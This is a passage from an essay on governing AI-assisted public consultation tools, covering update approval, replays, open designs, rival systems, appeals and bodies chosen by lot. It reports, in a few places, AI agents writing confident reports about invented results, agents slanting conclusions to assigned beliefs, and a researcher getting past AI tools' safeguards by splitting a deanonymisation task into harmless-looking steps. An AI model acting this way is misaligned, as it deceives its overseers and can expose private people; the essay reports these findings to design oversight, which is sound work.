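| Notice | Tell participants inside the tool, for example 30 days ahead | Slower improvements |
| Replay | Run the old and new versions on stored contributions from past deliberations | Computing, staff time and secure storage |
| Limit on changed results | Stop the release if the update changes more past results than the contract allows | Delays to some real improvements |
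| Outside approval | Get a signature from someone the operator does not employ and cannot dismiss | A fee, several days' delay and the search for a competent person |
| Emergency rule | Make urgent repairs at once, then submit them for review | Staff on call, and sometimes a paused deliberation |

If the operator finds a serious bug during a deliberation, it can publish the results from both the original and corrected versions. The change log should include edits to prompts and to the rules about who may contribute, since allowing AI writers changed Community Notes even though its formula stayed the same. If a detail would help people manipulate the tool, the operator can give it to the auditor and publish only a general description.

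Computing is rarely the main expense of a replay. Consult cost £240 for Britain's water review. At that price, running ten consultations of that size five times with both versions would cost £24,000, and most consultations are much smaller. Staff time may well cost more, because experts have to check the results. A new facilitator needs to be tested with human participants, not only by replay.

The limit on changed results needs a careful definition. Suppose a tool scores 1,000 proposals and publishes the best 90. An update removes 45 of them and publishes 45 others. The other 910 proposals keep the same status, so the operator can truthfully report 91% agreement even though half the published list is new. A better measure is the Jaccard similarity, which *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* uses to compare its reruns. For an old list *A* and a new list *B*, it is

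*J* = (number of items on both lists) / (number of items on either list)

Here it is 45/135, or about 33%.

For deliberations that end in a single winner, the operator can count how often an update changes the winner. Suppose the commissioner has 40 past deliberations on file. Before they are replayed, the approver should write down which option the operator would probably have preferred in each case. Rerunning the old version changes the winner in two of them, because a language model's answers vary. If the new version changes three, there is little cause for concern. If it changes eight, the approver should check who benefits. If the update were neutral, with each change equally likely to help or hurt the operator, seven or more of the eight would favour the operator only about 3.5% of the time. A replay with no changes would be reassuring, but an update that changes 7% of results could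 still pass all 40 cases by luck about one time in 20.

An update that exceeds the limit may still be good. If the old version dropped comments in Spanish, fixing it should change some results. The approver should be able to allow such an update and publish the reason. Ten small updates that each change 5% of results could together change as many as half, so the operator should compare each new version with both the previous version and the one the auditor first approved.

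The commissioner is often a poor approver because it may want a particular result. In California the commissioner and the operator are even in the same chain of command. An outside auditor or a small panel of past participants would be more independent, though the panel would need technical help. Either could start approving everything out of habit, so the commissioner should publish how many updates the approver has rejected or sent back.

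The emergency rule should name the dangers it covers, such as a leak of personal data, an attack on the tool or the sudden loss of its model. In those cases, the operator could immediately switch off a feature or return to the last approved version, but would need approval to introduce a new design. If the model is lost, the operator should pause the deliberation until the approver accepts a replacement. The operator should log every emergency change within a day, and the approver should review it within a week. No result should become final before that review, even if that delays a vote. Musk said he wanted to change Community Notes because outsiders were gaming it. That could justify an emergency change, but the approver should see the evidence before the change becomes permanent.

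## Safeguards: open designs and rival systems

A contract can require the operator to log every update, but outsiders must be able to check that the log is accurate. Publishing the design makes this possible. If a rival system exists, people can compare the two or switch to the rival.

A vendor can call a tool "open" after publishing very little of it, so a commissioner should ask for each part by name:

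| Published part | What an outsider can do with it | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Code | See how the tool groups, filters and counts | The version and settings that the operator used |
| Prompts | Spot instructions that favour one side | How the model responds to them |
| Model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) | Rerun the same model, even after its supplier withdraws it | Why the model behaves as it does |
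| Training data | Find out whose judgments shaped the model, and retrain it without them | Choices that the developer made during training |
| Contributions | Summarise or count them again with any tool | Comments that the operator deleted first |
| Logs | Retrace this particular result, including discarded attempts | Attempts that the operator made off the record |

A commissioner who can get either the contributions or the code, but not both, should usually choose the contributions, because outsiders can then check the result with other tools even if the vendor keeps its code secret. The code alone shows how the tool would count votes, but not whether it counted a particular set of votes correctly. Enríquez and colleagues praise the open-source release of Polis because it lets outsiders verify how the software finds consensus, but to check a particular Polis result, outsiders also need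 the votes and the settings.

Logs matter more as AI agents do more of the work. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) had AI agents carry out 4,946 statistical analyses. In trial runs, some agents wrote confident reports about results they had invented. The finished report alone would not have been enough to check for this, so the researchers gave an AI auditor the full transcript of each run, with its code and intermediate results, to compare the reported numbers with the ones the agent had computed.

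### Openness and participants' privacy

Publishing contributions can expose the people who wrote them. In December 2025 Anthropic released 1,250 anonymised interviews with professionals about their use of AI. Tianshi Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used ordinary AI tools with web search to link 6 of 24 interviews with scientists to specific scientific works, which sometimes identified the interviewee. *AgentDoxx* (2026) searched for all 1,250 people, and a first pass produced a high-confidence candidate for 124 of them (9.9%). Some of those candidates may be wrong, since the same interview can lead to different people on different runs. But the searches are easy, and Li got around the AI tools' safeguards by splitting the task into harmless-looking steps.

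Consultation comments are usually shorter than interviews, which should make them harder to trace. But a neighbour could easily identify a fire survivor who mentions a street, a job and an insurer, even with the survivor's name removed.

One compromise is to keep the text in a locked computing environment, where outsiders can run their own tools but receive only counts and scores. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes a similar arrangement for overseeing public institutions, in which AI systems examine confidential records and report their findings without releasing the data. Whoever runs the environment decides who may test the tool, so a university or public archive would be a better host than the operator. A few auditors still need to read the comments.

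### Showing that the published version is the one running

A *hash* is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. Changing one letter of the file gives a completely different string. Before a consultation opens, the operator can publish hashes of its code, prompts, settings and model weights. It can keep the prompts private until voting ends, because anyone can later hash the disclosed prompts and compare the result with the published hash. A mismatch proves that the files are different. Even if the hashes match, the operator might have run other files, because a match proves only that it had these ones.

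An outsider who has the contributions can rerun the published version. A vote count should match exactly. For a language model's summary, the operator should explain any difference much larger than the usual variation between runs.

Some processors offer a further check called *remote attestation*. The chip hashes the program it has loaded and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built in. Outsiders can then tell which program is running, as long as they trust the manufacturer and nobody has broken into the chip. This would be most useful for an AI mediator, whose work outsiders cannot rerun because it holds secrets they may not see. An ordinary consultation can manage with hashes and reruns. Forethought suggests transparent code and cryptographic security for mediators in high-stakes negotiations, but considers the necessary security unachievable today. It recommends that somebody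 explore how to prove what code is running on a computer in the same room.

These checks do not reveal comments that the operator deleted before the tool read them. The operator can publish a hash of every contribution and give each participant a receipt, so that people can confirm theirs is on the list. The hash should also cover a random number printed on the receipt. Otherwise anyone could hash the word "agree" and see who voted that way. Receipts won't stop an operator from inventing participants, so someone also has to compare the published list with a list of eligible people.

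### The limits of openness

A tool can pass all these checks and still be manipulative, as Enríquez and colleagues warned. Suppose a council publishes everything, including a prompt that tells the model to "lead with points the council can act on". The summary puts complaints about the council's past conduct last, and every rerun does the same. Because the prompt is public, a critic can point to the instruction that caused this, but somebody still has to notice it, object and get it changed.

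An experiment by Bertran and colleagues shows that slanted analyses can pass an inspection. They told some agents that the hypothesis was implausible and told others to look for evidence for it, in the most extreme version by trying analyses until one supported it. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between these two extremes, depending on the dataset. An auditor rejected more than half of the analyses by the agents told to look for support and about a fifth of the others, but the instructions still shifted the conclusions of the analyses it approved.

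Few people have the time or skill to inspect a tool's code. *Human/AI Collective Intelligence for Deliberative Democracy* (De Liddo, Anastasiou and Buckingham Shum, 2026) reports on five workshops with 35 people from civic and advocacy groups. Participants said one of the main things missing from existing deliberations was a clear account of how a process reached its outcome. A public code repository does not provide that account, so the critics a commissioner pays to inspect a tool should also explain their findings in plain language.

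Open projects can also come under the control of a few people. The sociologist Robert Michels argued in the early twentieth century that as organisations grow, a small group takes over and pursues its own interests. Shaw and Hill (2014), in *Laboratories of Oligarchy?*, tested this on 683 large wikis, websites that volunteers write together, using every edit from 2004 to April 2010. The odds that a wiki would appoint a new administrator fell by 19% when its number of contributors rose about 2.7-fold. As wikis grew, administrators also did more of the administrative work and reversed more edits by experienced members.

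Some of those edits may have deserved it. The figures are also averages, and Shaw and Hill found that some wikis stayed more democratic, though they could not explain why. Wikis also differ from software projects, and according to *Deconstructing written rules and hierarchy in peer produced software communities* (2022), it was still unclear whether open-source projects follow the same pattern.

An auditor can apply similar measures to an open deliberation tool by checking how many people can approve changes to the code, when the newest of them gained that right, and how often they reject work by experienced contributors. Decidim, an open-source participation platform that began in Barcelona, has at least spread formal control: according to its own history, the city council handed maintenance of the code to a members' association in 2019. An auditor would need to make similar counts there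 to establish whether ordinary members have much influence.

### Comparing independent systems

Suppose a commissioner has two systems process the same comments, and each misses a certain kind of slant 10% of the time. If the misses are unrelated, both systems miss it 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). But if both run on the same model, and a flaw in that model makes them fail together 8% of the time, the second system is much less useful, because it only reduces the misses from 10% to 8%.

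Let *c* be the chance that a shared cause makes every system miss the slant, and *q* the chance that any one system misses it for its own reasons when the shared cause is absent. Then one system misses it with probability *c* + (1 − *c*)*q*, and two both miss it with probability *c* + (1 − *c*)*q*². Keeping each system's total at 10% gives:

| Misses from a shared cause | One system misses | Two both miss | Three all miss |
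|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 2% | 10% | 2.7% | 2.1% |
| 5% | 10% | 5.3% | 5.0% |
| 8% | 10% | 8.0% | 8.0% |

In the last row, the second system catches only a fifth of what the first one misses, and the third adds almost nothing.

Engineers learned long ago not to assume that separately built systems fail independently. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities separately write the same anti-missile program, then ran a million tests on each version. Every version passed more than 99% of them. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as their individual failure rates would predict if the failures were unrelated. Some parts of a problem are harder than others, and different people get them wrong in the same way. For example,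 more than one student had forgotten that three points can lie on a straight line in two different orders.

AI models often make the same mistakes, even when different companies built them. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even across companies. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer to more than 99.8% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) therefore treats different vendors as weak evidence of independence, and recommends measuring independence again whenever a model is updated.

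Changing only the prompt is even less likely to produce a real rival. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. The choice of model had the largest effect on whether programs failed together, while the style of prompt made almost no difference. Letting the programs vote gave less than half the improvement it would have given if their failures had been independent.

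A second system can still be worth having. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the anti-missile experiment with 48 AI-written programs. The programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with about 115 expected by chance. Yet when three programs voted on each answer, average failures fell from 387 per million to 131.

Voting suits that problem because every test has a right answer and the programs were usually right. It can do harm when most systems share a mistake. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models scored 84.3% on questions about Colombian law, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer. If four systems describe residents as content and a fifth finds an angry minority, an auditor should check the residents' comments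 rather than accept the majority's answer.

### Measuring whether a rival is independent

The commissioner can measure shared blind spots by planting slants. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, did the same with errors, planting 150 in 30 pieces of AI-written code and text. Two separate reviews by the model that wrote the pieces found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of those reviews with one by another company's model raised this to 56.7%. Two reviews by the outside model did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may come from the outside model's ability as well as its difference from the first model.

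For a deliberation tool, the commissioner could prepare 100 summaries of old consultations, each with a known slant, such as a missing minority or an objection without its reason. Suppose each of two checking systems misses 10. If their misses are unrelated, both should miss about one of the same summaries. They would both miss four or more of the same summaries by chance less than 1% of the time. The commissioner should include fair summaries too, because using two systems also produces more false alarms. If each system independently flags 10% of fair summaries, together they will wrongly flag 19%.

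People can serve as a rival system that doesn't rely on the same model. Baumann and colleagues found that researchers who used only 100 human labels reported a non-existent effect about 10% of the time, compared with 30% to 40% when they added machine labels without correcting for errors. However, a sample that small can miss rare views. A random sample of 100 comments will almost certainly include a view held by 5% of contributors, but it will miss a view held by 1% about 37% of the time.

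Parallel runs seem to be rare. Researchers have rerun published votes and compared several methods on stored opinions. Canada's government used four commercial models on one consultation, but a single public body chose all four and controlled the published account. There is no well-documented public decision in which separately controlled tools processed the same contributions and their operators published every result before the decision. Forethought proposes something close to this for arbitration. An AI would receive the evidence in real disputes and reach its own conclusions, while the ordinary process continued to decide the cases. A city could do the same with a consultation.

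### Who chooses which result to publish

Rival systems are good at catching a slant because they are independent, but that independence also gives a dishonest operator different results to choose from, as repeated runs of one model do. If each of five independent systems has a 30% chance of producing the result the operator wants, the chance that at least one does is 83%, compared with 30% for five copies that always agree. An operator that is free to choose which result to publish can then announce that an independent system confirmed its view.

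AI has made this kind of selection easy. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) found that giving AI agents different personas was enough to make them report opposing conclusions from the same data, in line with their assigned beliefs. It proposes logging many plausible analyses and calculating an *m-value*, the probability that such an analysis would give a claim at least as extreme as the published one. An m-value of 0.03 would mean that only about 3 in 100 plausible analyses gave a claim that extreme. The calculation depends on which analyses count as plausible, so the operator should not be the only one choosing them.

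Baumann and colleagues recommend registering the choices in advance and reporting every combination tried. For rival deliberation tools, the contract should name the systems, their settings and the number of runs. Each system should send its result directly to an outside auditor, who publishes all the results together. The commissioner should say in advance what happens if the systems disagree. A rival system is not independent if its provider's fee depends on the operator's approval, even if it uses a different model.

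When the results differ, the auditor may be able to trace the disagreement to one decision. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) gave 150 agents, all running Anthropic's Claude Code, the same financial data and six hypotheses. They disagreed about as much as human teams do, but a few choices of method explained most of the spread, and in some cases a single choice explained nearly all of it. If two consultation tools disagree because one merged "cheaper buses" with "free buses", residents can understand the difference and say which reading is right. They would learn much less from an average of the two results.

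### Forks and the freedom to leave

A *fork* is an independent copy of an open system that others can run and change. In principle, an operator will treat users better if they can take the code and leave. In September 2015, Madrid presented Decide Madrid, a participation site built on Consul software. Barcelona used its own copy from 1 February 2016 to 8 February 2017, which is preserved in decidim.barcelona's *Citizen Participation and Open Government Application*. According to Decidim's history, the two cities' teams split over "technopolitical differences". Barcelona then launched entirely new software, Decidim, which more than 450 cities and organisations have since adopted.

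Barcelona could start with working software and replace it once the disagreement became serious. It also had the budget, technical staff and authority to move its whole consultation at once, which its residents could not have done. The fork protected the council from depending on another public body, but it gave residents no similar protection against the council.

Most other forks are local adaptations. Consul Democracy (2025) lists city versions from Munich to São Paulo, some of which send improvements back to the main project. Polis has many copies and rewrites too, including one run by Taiwan's government. These forks show that copying the software is practical, but each serves its own users or project, and they seldom compete over the same decision.

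Users who want to leave need to be able to take their data with them. A useful export includes comments, votes, the links between them and the history of changes, in a format that another tool can read. Consent forms should allow the transfer, and someone has to pay for hosting. Before signing a long contract, a commissioner can test all this cheaply by asking another team to rebuild one old consultation from the export.

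Even then, people may stay because everyone else does. Suppose 1,000 residents use a discussion tool, and its value to each person is its quality multiplied by the number of users. A fork has 20% higher quality. If *n* people move, the fork is worth 1.2*n* to each person there and the old tool is worth 1,000 − *n* to each person who stays. The fork is worth more only after about 455 people have moved, so the first few hundred to move would be worse off. A residents' association could get around this by having people promise to move once 500 others have signed up.

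Leaving doesn't protect people from a decision that binds everyone. A resident who abandons the official consultation on a zoning plan still has to live with the plan, and the consultation has one fewer critic. If half the town uses a fork, the two consultations may produce contradictory results, and the council can recognise the one it prefers. An unofficial consultation can still embarrass the council or give opponents evidence, but it can't replace a right to challenge the official result.

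Users have more choice about coordination tools before a deal than after it. Two companies of similar size can reject an AI arbitrator while they negotiate a contract, but once they have signed, leaving may be a breach. When a dominant platform writes a small seller's contract, competition between arbitrators might even make things worse for the seller, because arbitrators have a reason to please the platform that repeatedly chooses among them.

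### Tools that look for weaknesses in the rules

AI can also analyse the rules themselves, which Forethought calls *charter tech*. In its sketch, a system reads a constitution, company charter or set of community rules and models who has power, what they want and what they know. It then predicts how the rules might fail, looks for ways people could abuse them and proposes safer versions. A commissioner could use it to discover that the rules let an operator change how votes are counted after seeing them.

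Forethought warns that charter tech could do harm unless access is widely distributed, because anyone who finds a weakness can exploit it instead of fixing it. A tool that only a few people have could help them capture a company, weaken a democracy or plan a coup. Forethought still thinks charter tech could be very beneficial if it is widely distributed and transparent, partly because people may have to make many important governance decisions quickly as AI advances.

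The warning is sound, but wide access may not be enough. An attacker needs to find only one usable weakness, while defenders have to find it, agree on a repair and have the authority to make it. If a club can amend its rules only at an annual meeting, a loophole published in February could stay open for months. A company that can afford 10,000 simulated attacks on a town's consultation rules will also probably find more weaknesses than a residents' group that can afford ten.

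Consultations could partly solve this problem by borrowing a practice from software security, where researchers often report a flaw privately to the people who can fix it, then publish it after a deadline. An outside auditor could run the analysis before the rules take effect, give the commissioner a few weeks to repair them, and publish the findings and the repairs before anyone votes. The deadline is essential because the commissioner may benefit from the weakness. Opposition groups should receive the findings at the same time as the commissioner, and public money for their own analysis would make access less unequal.

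## Safeguards: appeals, divided powers and outside oversight

Outsiders who find a slant in a tool, whether by reading its prompts or by running a rival system, usually can't make the operator fix it. They need an effective way to contest it, but many consultations offer only a complaints form. The form goes to the organisation that made the mistake, which can answer late, without giving reasons, or not at all.

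In the invented town from earlier, 45 of 300 residents opposed closing the high street to cars, mostly because they have trouble walking. Suppose the published summary leaves them out, and one of them, a woman who uses a walking frame, wants to challenge it.

| What she needs | What the town should provide | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A message with her comment, the theme the tool gave it and the sentence of the summary that covers it | She never learns that the summary left her out |
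| Access to the record | The other comments without names, the prompts and every run of the tool | She can show that her own view is missing, but not that 44 others are |
| Standing (the right to bring a case) | An appeal open to anyone who commented and to groups such as a disability charity | The town replies that the summary harmed nobody in particular |
| An independent judge | Someone whom neither the town nor the operator can dismiss | The person who wrote the prompt rules on the prompt |
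| A deadline | Two weeks to appeal and two more for a ruling, all before the council votes | She wins after the street has closed |
| Power to correct or annul | An order for a new summary, and a new vote if councillors relied on the old one | She gets an apology |

The tool can write the notices itself, but it may wrongly match her comment to a vague sentence about "access", so she should decide whether that sentence covers her point.

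The judge also needs a standard, because even a good summary leaves some things out. The town could announce beforehand that a summary must include any objection from at least 5% of contributors, and any fact that could make the plan dangerous or unlawful. The objection from the 45 opponents would qualify, because they are 15% of contributors. So would the fact that fire engines use the street, even though only one resident pointed it out.

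A correction has to reach everything that relied on the mistake. On Habermolt, a platform where AI agents deliberate for their users, Low and colleagues found that correcting an agent's notes changes only what the agent writes afterwards. Opinions it has already submitted stay unchanged until the user finds and edits each one, so the more an agent has submitted, the more its user has to correct. The platform also can't tell whether a user is fixing an agent's error or has had a change of mind. An appeals process should include asking the user which it is, because only an error casts doubt on past results.

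Large consultations could receive more appeals than anyone can hear. If 1% of the roughly 50,000 responses to Britain's water review had led to an appeal, and each appeal had taken two hours, hearing them would have taken about 1,000 hours, far more than experts spent checking the tool's output. The judge could group appeals about the same omission and hear one of them, which would also stop a campaign from blocking a decision with thousands of identical complaints. However, Habermolt's users rarely revised anything, which suggests that too few appeals are a more likely problem.

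### A jury for appeals

Bagg proposes that the independent judge be a citizen oversight jury, chosen by lot from the general population to serve for a few days or weeks. It would hear advocates for both sides and answer one narrow question, such as whether an official decision favoured a private interest at the public's expense. A group with standing could bring the case, or any decision above a certain size could trigger a review automatically. Depending on the law that created it, the jury could overturn the decision or only refer it to judges, experts or legislators.

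For a deliberation tool, the jury might be asked whether a summary left out an objection that the rules required it to include. Twelve people could settle that in a day. Judging whether the summary was good would be much harder, and the jurors would depend more on whoever explained the subject.

Bagg would also vary the burden of proof with the type of case. Someone who asks only for a correction should have to show that something is missing. Someone who accuses the operator of capture should have to show that the operator chose or kept the slant for its effect. The town should repay the costs of people who win their appeals, since few residents can afford an expert on language models. The idea is still a proposal, but ordinary trials have used the same arrangement for centuries.

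### Ostbelgien's three bodies

An appeal comes after the damage, so some governments also try to prevent any one body from controlling a whole deliberation. The parliament of Belgium's German-speaking Community (Ostbelgien) went further than most in February 2019, when it created a permanent citizens' dialogue and divided the work among three bodies.

The Permanent Secretariat is a small team of civil servants, appointed by the parliament's administration, who handle money and logistics. The Citizens' Council has 24 members, drawn by lot from people who have already served in an assembly. They serve for 18 months, and eight leave every six months. The Council chooses each assembly's question by a two-thirds majority, appoints the experts and facilitators, supervises the Secretariat, and tracks what happens to the recommendations. Each assembly has 25 to 50 residents, also chosen by lot. It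 adopts recommendations by consensus or a four-fifths majority and sends them to parliament along with minority opinions.

The Belgian constitution reserves lawmaking for parliament and government, so the assemblies can only advise. But parliament must discuss the recommendations with the people who wrote them, give public reasons for any it rejects, and report its progress to the Council every year.

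Between March and May 2023, 17 people gave interviews about how easily somebody could capture this process: two of its designers, four Council members, ten assembly members and one parliamentary official. They said the Secretariat had much more power than the designers had intended. Council members meet once a month for a small fee, so the Secretariat draws up the list of experts, and the Council had accepted that list every time. One Council member said that manipulation of the list would be very hard to notice. The Council had also asked the Secretariat to take over following up the recommendations. The official was sometimes uncomfortable with the Secretariat having this much informal power, and was glad that parliament was watching too.

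None of this is evidence of capture. The interviewees were a convenience sample, and many had never thought about capture before the interviews. They could describe only opportunities for it, and they may have missed some.

They also described how assembly members and academic observers complained that the facilitator, a private consultant who worked alone, was steering the discussion. The organisers replaced him after a meeting with everyone involved. This is the best evidence from Ostbelgien that divided powers help, but everybody in the room could see what the facilitator was doing. A slanted list of experts would have been much harder to spot. The Secretariat organised the meeting, and it could hardly have done the same for a complaint about itself.

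The dialogue was weakest after the assemblies finished. Tired members went home, and the few who presented the recommendations to parliament were mostly older, highly educated men. Some Council members trusted politicians to pick the best recommendations, although the Council's job was to monitor their choices. Journalists from several countries had covered the launch, but even the regional press rarely reported what the assemblies discussed or recommended. A duty to give public reasons does little if nobody reads them. A city can't make newspapers cover its consultation, but it can send the reasons to every person and organisation that took part.

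Like the Secretariat, the operator of an AI tool works full time, knows the system and prepares what everybody else sees, so it will gradually gain power whatever the rules are. An oversight council needs paid time and its own technical adviser. It should also occasionally do one of the operator's jobs from scratch, such as listing the themes.

### What practitioners worry about

Ireland's citizens' assemblies have been more influential than Ostbelgien's but less independent. Saintraint (2026), in *Gatekeepers or Guardians?*, notes that the prime minister appoints both the chair and the secretary, although an OECD guideline says that a team separate from the commissioning authority should run the process. Civil servants replied that the public already trusts them to run core institutions, which is reasonable, and hiring a private firm would bring other problems. Ireland's assemblies have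 also improved from within, for example by starting to pay members. But no law requires a government to call an assembly, and the current government hasn't called one.

Lucy Parry and Nicole Curato interviewed 62 people around the world who commission, design, run, evaluate or promote mini-publics. According to Curato, in *New report examines risks to the governance of deliberative assemblies*, they found five areas of risk:

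- **Economic pressure.** Organisers sometimes felt compelled to accept projects with too little time or a predetermined outcome, because turning them down could have endangered their own organisation.
- **Control by the commissioner.** Some commissioners set a very narrow task or restricted the experts and information.
- **Orthodox design.** Organisers may copy a standard format that ignores local conditions and reproduces existing inequalities.
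- **Poor governance.** Outsiders often can't see who chose the experts, set the agenda or drafted the report.
- **Unclear impact.** Without a procedure for following up, officials can ignore the recommendations, and participants lose faith.

The interviews don't show how common these problems are, but people who earn their living from mini-publics have little reason to invent faults in them. Their accounts of economic pressure are especially believable because such pressure is embarrassing to admit. An AI vendor with one large public customer would face the same pressure. A commissioner can reduce it by paying the full fee whatever the result and letting an outside body decide whether to renew the contract.

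Parry and Curato suggest giving participants influence over the agenda and the choice of experts, and setting up independent oversight bodies. Some interviewees wanted clearer common standards, while others feared that fixed standards would make the orthodoxy worse.

### Bouricius's bodies chosen by lot

*Democracy Through Multi-Body Sortition* (Bouricius, 2013) takes the division of powers much further. Its model is Athens after 403 BCE, where no single body controlled a law from start to finish. Bouricius would give each stage of lawmaking to a separate group and fill nearly all of the groups by lot. The last column below applies his design to an AI tool, an application he did not discuss.

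| Body | Its job in Bouricius's design | Its job for an AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda Council | Chooses topics, though citizens can add one by petition | Approves the question and the list of options |
| Interest Panels | About 12 volunteers each, who draft proposals | Write options, with or without a model's help |
| Review Panel | About 150 people serving perhaps three years, who hear experts and produce a final bill | Checks the summary against the comments and settles the final text |
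| Policy Jury | At least 400 people, who hear both sides and vote in secret without discussion | Accepts or rejects the result |
| Rules Council | Sets procedures for the other bodies | Fixes the aggregation rule, thresholds and number of runs |
| Oversight Council | Judges whether staff are fair, and probably hires and fires them | Chooses the operator, approves updates and hears complaints of slant |

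The Rules Council is the cleverest part of the design because its members have little to gain from a slanted rule. They serve limited terms and can't know which future proposals a rule will help. The separate jury also matters, because people often become attached to a text they draft, and they are likely to write a more moderate one if strangers have to approve it.

The full design is meant for a state or a nation. Bouricius thinks a town needs only one council to watch over procedure and staff. Even a jury of 400, if it sat for two days, would use only 800 days of people's time, compared with about 1,300 for the 108 members of Climate Assembly UK.

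An AI tool could undo this division without anybody changing the rules. If the same model suggests the agenda, drafts the options, summarises the comments and briefs the jury, then whoever controls the model can influence every stage. The bodies should at least use different models for drafting and checking, and the jury should hear from human advocates on each side.

### Can outsiders capture people chosen by lot?

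Supporters of sortition, the selection of officials by lot, have good reasons to expect independence. Nobody can buy a place in a fair lottery. Members have no campaign to fund and no political career to protect, and they don't share all the blind spots of professional politicians. They also have roughly equal power. An outsider would have to win over 16 of the 24 members of Ostbelgien's Council to push a question through, and nine to block one. *Representation, Bicameralism, Political Equality, and Sortition* (Abizadeh, 2020) argues for similar reasons that Canada should choose its Senate by lot, to protect it against capture by the powerful few. Abizadeh would keep an elected chamber alongside the Senate because voters can't hold people chosen by lot to account.

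*Is Random Selection a Cure for the Ills of Electoral Representation?* (Landa and Pevnick, 2020) argues that this missing accountability could make capture worse. An industry known for giving good jobs to helpful former members could influence current members without offering an explicit bribe. An elected politician who goes too far may lose the next election, but a member chosen by lot is leaving anyway and has one chance to profit. Severe penalties might deter this, but they would also frighten off cautious people, so the body would no longer resemble the public.

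Term length creates another difficulty. Members who serve briefly depend on officials for information, and officials who dislike a decision can wait for the next group. Longer terms give members time to learn, but also give lobbyists time to get to know them. In the lower chambers of US states, shorter term limits have shifted power from legislators to organised interests. This fits the concern about short terms, although those legislators were elected.

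Landa and Pevnick also argue that the good record of existing mini-publics is not an adequate reply, because so little has depended on most of them that few people had a reason to corrupt them. Boston Review's *Lottocracy* adds that if the powerful already shape what voters believe, members chosen by lot may arrive with the same beliefs. Bagg cites the philosopher Lachlan Umbers's warning that the facilitators of a legislature chosen by lot would become very powerful, and that concentrated interests would make extraordinary efforts to capture them.

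Both sides argue mostly from theory, since no country has a legislature chosen by lot. The critics are most convincing about bodies with broad powers. Landa and Pevnick themselves support using lot-chosen groups to improve the information available to elected officials. Bagg accepts much of their case, so he wants to limit lot-chosen citizens to narrow questions.

A panel that can reject a vendor's update is somewhere in between, because it decides a narrow question that may be worth millions. The commissioner could use a new jury for each important update, ask it to vote in secret, and forbid its members to work for the vendor for a few years. A secret vote makes bribery less attractive because the briber can't check how the members voted. The panel's technical advisers need stricter rules than its members, because a vendor could win over two advisers far more easily than a majority of the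 jury. Similarly, an outsider in Ostbelgien would do better to start with the Secretariat.

### Who oversees the overseers?

Every safeguard so far adds another party that someone could capture. If an auditor approves the operator's updates, someone has to check that the auditor is honest, and then someone has to check that person. This chain either never ends or ends with someone nobody checks.

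The bodies can also check one another. In Athens, as Bouricius describes it, a Council of 500 prepared business for the People's Assembly but could not pass laws. From 402 BCE the Assembly could ask for a new law, but only a Legislative Panel of 1,001 citizens could pass it. The People's Courts could overrule the Assembly but couldn't pass anything themselves.

The operator of an AI tool might write updates but be unable to install them. A jury could approve an update but not write one. An auditor could suspend the tool but not alter it, and a council of past participants could appoint and dismiss the auditor. To slant the tool, someone would then have to win over several of these parties at once, or get a biased change past them unnoticed.

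One person or organization can hold power over every body in such a circle without this being obvious. An inspector should list who appoints, pays, dismisses and informs each body, and check whether the same name appears repeatedly. In Ostbelgien that name is parliament. It funds the dialogue and decides what to do with the recommendations, and its administration appoints the Secretariat, though voters can remove parliament's members. In California the governor's administration would appear repeatedly. If the same AI assistant prepared the papers that every body read, its supplier would belong on the list too.

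Mutual vetoes also protect whatever is already in place. If the auditor finds a slant that favours the operator, the operator can preserve it by rejecting every proposed repair. The contract should specify what happens if they still disagree after 30 days, and in this case the sensible default is to stop using the tool. Bodies that work together for years may also begin to do each other favours. Choosing members by lot and replacing them often makes this harder, because members can't count on being there long enough to have a favour returned.

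In Bouricius's design, the Rules Council writes procedures for all the other bodies, but no body is assigned to write procedures for the Rules Council. An elected legislature or a constitution would probably have to do that. A circle of oversight therefore still requires trust, but the people at its edge, such as voters, judges and journalists, have much less to do every day than a single supervisor would.

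### Keeping language models out of the decision

*Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2024) proposes keeping language models out of formal decisions, which would avoid part of the problem. It argues that a procedure for settling conflicts between people has to be fair, simple, secure, transparent and contestable. A majority vote, with protection for basic rights and permanent minorities, meets these conditions. The losers can see how it worked and check the count, which gives them a reason to accept the result. When a model writes a group's consensus statement, nobody can show how it got from people's opinions to the text, and another run might have produced a different statement.

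They worry less about other uses. Models could help people find information, translate official documents, and argue more calmly online. Models might also summarise public consultations, if their summaries met a higher standard than those of civil servants. The standard would need to be higher because one model can repeat the same bias in every consultation in the country, while different people make different mistakes, which partly cancel out.

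Their evidence that models summarise long documents badly dates from about 2024, and current models are much better. But the argument about the losers doesn't depend on the models' ability, because a more capable model could still leave them with no way to check how it reached the result.

A designer could address part of this problem by separating drafting from counting. In the Habermas Machine, a model writes the statements, but the members rank them, and anyone with the rankings can repeat the final count. Before the members rank anything, though, a simulated election discards most of the drafts, and that step is much harder to defend by this standard. A city could let models draft, translate and sort, but require a published count or a named official for every step that removes an option.

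As Lazar and Manuali accept, the line between formal and informal is also blurry, because a summary with no legal force can in effect settle a decision.

Critics who think that talk of neutral deliberation hides a struggle for power put more trust in lasting organisations than in better procedures. In the United States, for example, doctors and scientists at first dominated the argument over a new algorithm for allocating donated kidneys, but they then had to include patients and the families of donors. The groups argued for about ten years and reached a compromise that most, though not all, could accept. They had enough at stake to stay involved, and over time they learned how the system worked.

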